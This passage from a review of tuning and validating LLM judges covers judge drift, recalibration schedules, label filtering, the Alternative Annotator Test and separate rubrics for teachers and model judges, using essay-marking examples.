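The same update brought the judge closer to the outcomes on recent work and further from them on older work. The samples are tiny, and the 95% interval for the gain on recent changes runs from 0.00 to 0.74. Shahidi and colleagues conclude that teams should recalibrate whenever the agent changes. A team that still receives the older kind of work would need to include it in the tuning set or keep the old prompt for it.

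Outcomes are also noisy labels, because people abandon good code for reasons such as a duplicate change. A model therefore read each training example with its outcome and set the example aside if it couldn't explain the outcome from what the judge would see. It set aside 60% of changes abandoned after review but only 5.5% of those adopted. In a test with a quarter of the labels deliberately reversed, this step cut the share of wrong labels only from 25% to 20%. It kept 19 of the 22 bad changes labelled as good.

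An exam board could try something similar with marks that change on appeal. But students rarely appeal a mark that is too high, so the changed marks would reveal overly harsh marking far more often than overly generous marking.

### Tuning again when the work changes

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, studied repeated recalibration more directly. They use the term "judge drift" for a fixed judge's loss of agreement with people because the items it scores have changed. Their judges scored online-shopping chatbot conversations for bias, toxicity and personalisation, and they measured the gap between the judges' scores and the average human score on a five-point scale.

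Each run had 500 items in sequence. The program retuned the prompt after items 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, using only items it had already seen. After item 214, the mix of human scores changed abruptly. The table shows, for one type of sequence, how much tuning reduced the judge's error compared with the original prompt. Negative figures mean that tuning increased the error.

| Judge and tuning method | Before the change | Just after | After the next update | At the end |
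|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano, rubric rewriting | 58.0% | −12.1% | 10.8% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, GEPA then chosen examples | 50.6% | 20.5% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemma 4, rubric rewriting | 59.2% | −11.0% | 16.0% | 38.6% |
| Gemma 4, chosen examples | 39.7% | 39.5% | 33.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemma 4, added rules and examples | 58.7% | 31.3% | 45.8% | 51.0% |

The rewritten rubrics fitted the early items very well and then did worse than no tuning. Kleinkop and colleagues think the rubrics had become too specialised, though the experiment doesn't establish this. By the end, all twelve tested combinations of judge and method were again better than the untuned prompt across all three types of sequence, but most didn't regain their earlier advantage.

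No method was best in every case. Choosing examples made Gemma's scores very stable, but with GPT-5.4 nano a smaller version of the same method improved on the untuned prompt by only 5% to 11%. In an earlier comparison of 23 set-ups, only two balanced error and the use of tokens (the units of text that models process) well with both judges. Both were versions of rubric rewriting, the method that later performed worst under the change. Using more tokens didn't reliably help either. One Gemma set-up used 26.3 million without improving on a version that used 18.7 million.

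The timing of updates also affected the error. In a small follow-up with GPT-5.4 nano, the program retuned whenever the recent average error passed a threshold. The most responsive setting lowered the overall error of rubric rewriting from 0.53 to 0.47 points, while the least responsive raised it to 0.56. No schedule was best throughout, and reacting quickly requires more updates.

These results come from one dataset with three samples per condition. The program also received a human score for every item immediately. An exam board would probably get teachers' marks for only a few essays, weeks later, so it would notice a change more slowly.

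### A test for replacing a person

After tuning a judge, a team has to decide whether it is good enough to replace a human rater. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a rule that compares the judge with each human rater in turn. The rule needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

Suppose three teachers and the judge mark 100 essays. For each essay, the team checks whether the judge's mark or the first teacher's is closer to the other two teachers' marks. The judge is closer on 18 essays, the first teacher on 22, and they tie on 60. The judge is therefore at least as close on 78% of essays, and the first teacher on 82%.

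The test then subtracts an allowance from the teacher's figure because people cost more than models. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The result depends heavily on the allowance. The judge's 78% is significantly above 62%, the teacher's figure after the allowance for experts, but not significantly above 72%, the figure after the allowance for crowd workers. The team repeats the comparison for the other two teachers, corrects for running three tests, and accepts the judge if it wins against at least half of the teachers.

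On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models tested passed with some form of prompting. Results varied between criteria within a dataset. For instance, all the models that could read images passed on the colour of skin lesions but struggled with their shape. A team with an analytic rubric should therefore run the test on each criterion.

The test can also conflict with correlation. On the SummEval summaries, a small Mistral model's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts' scores, yet the model was at least as close as an expert 62% of the time. GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.54 but was at least as close only 48% of the time. Calderon and colleagues partly blame an imbalance in the scores. If most summaries deserve the same score, a judge that nearly always gives that score will often be closest, even though it can hardly rank the summaries.

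AltRA-Test, Omar and colleagues' later version of the test, drops the original's requirement that the same people label many of the same items. With an ordinary step-by-step prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. The figure rises to 95 if a combination counts as a pass when any of up to five prompting methods succeeds, but some of those extra passes could be luck. The best evidence for the test comes from a set of images with known answers. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

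Passing the test shows only that the judge preserves what the raters have in common. In simulations, a model that followed the larger of two groups usually passed even though it didn't represent the smaller one. Omar and colleagues also advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because the allowance grows with disagreement and a judge that answers at random can pass when the raters barely agree. A pass also applies only to the rubric the team tested. If the team keeps editing until the judge passes on the same essays, it is tuning the rubric to the test as well.

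### One rubric for people and another for the judge

A team can give the judge one version of the rubric and teachers another. Huynh and colleagues, who edited only the models' rubrics, argue that two rubrics can be equivalent without being identical. They cite research in which people without relevant knowledge needed more specific instructions than experts. The judge's version can include human-rated sample essays, or an instruction to give reasons before the score, without burdening teachers who don't need them. The teachers' marks also stay comparable from year to year, because their instructions don't change each time the team tunes the judge.

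One objection to using separate rubrics for teachers and the judge is that the rubrics may come to measure different things. Suppose the teachers' rubric assesses whether an essay's ideas follow in a sensible order. After several rounds of tuning, the judge's version counts linking words such as "however" and "therefore", because well-organised essays happened to contain more of them. The two versions give similar marks this year, but the marks diverge next year when students learn to add linking words.

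*Autorubric* (2026), which describes a tool for scoring with rubrics, holds the rubric's designer responsible for making sure the criteria match what the rubric is meant to measure. The tool makes the criteria explicit so that people can audit them, but it can't ensure that they match.

Different wording can be useful, though. If the judge overrates long essays and the teachers don't, telling only the judge to ignore length brings the two closer to measuring the same thing. To tell a helpful difference from a harmful one, the team can have some teachers mark a sample of essays with the judge's version while others use their own. If marks differ more between the two groups than within them, the versions probably measure different things. The sample should include essays likely to get different marks under the two versions, such as a well-ordered essay with no linking words and a muddled one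 full of them. This takes extra marking. Instructions that only correct a model's habits may also confuse people, so the team should leave them out of the teachers' copy.
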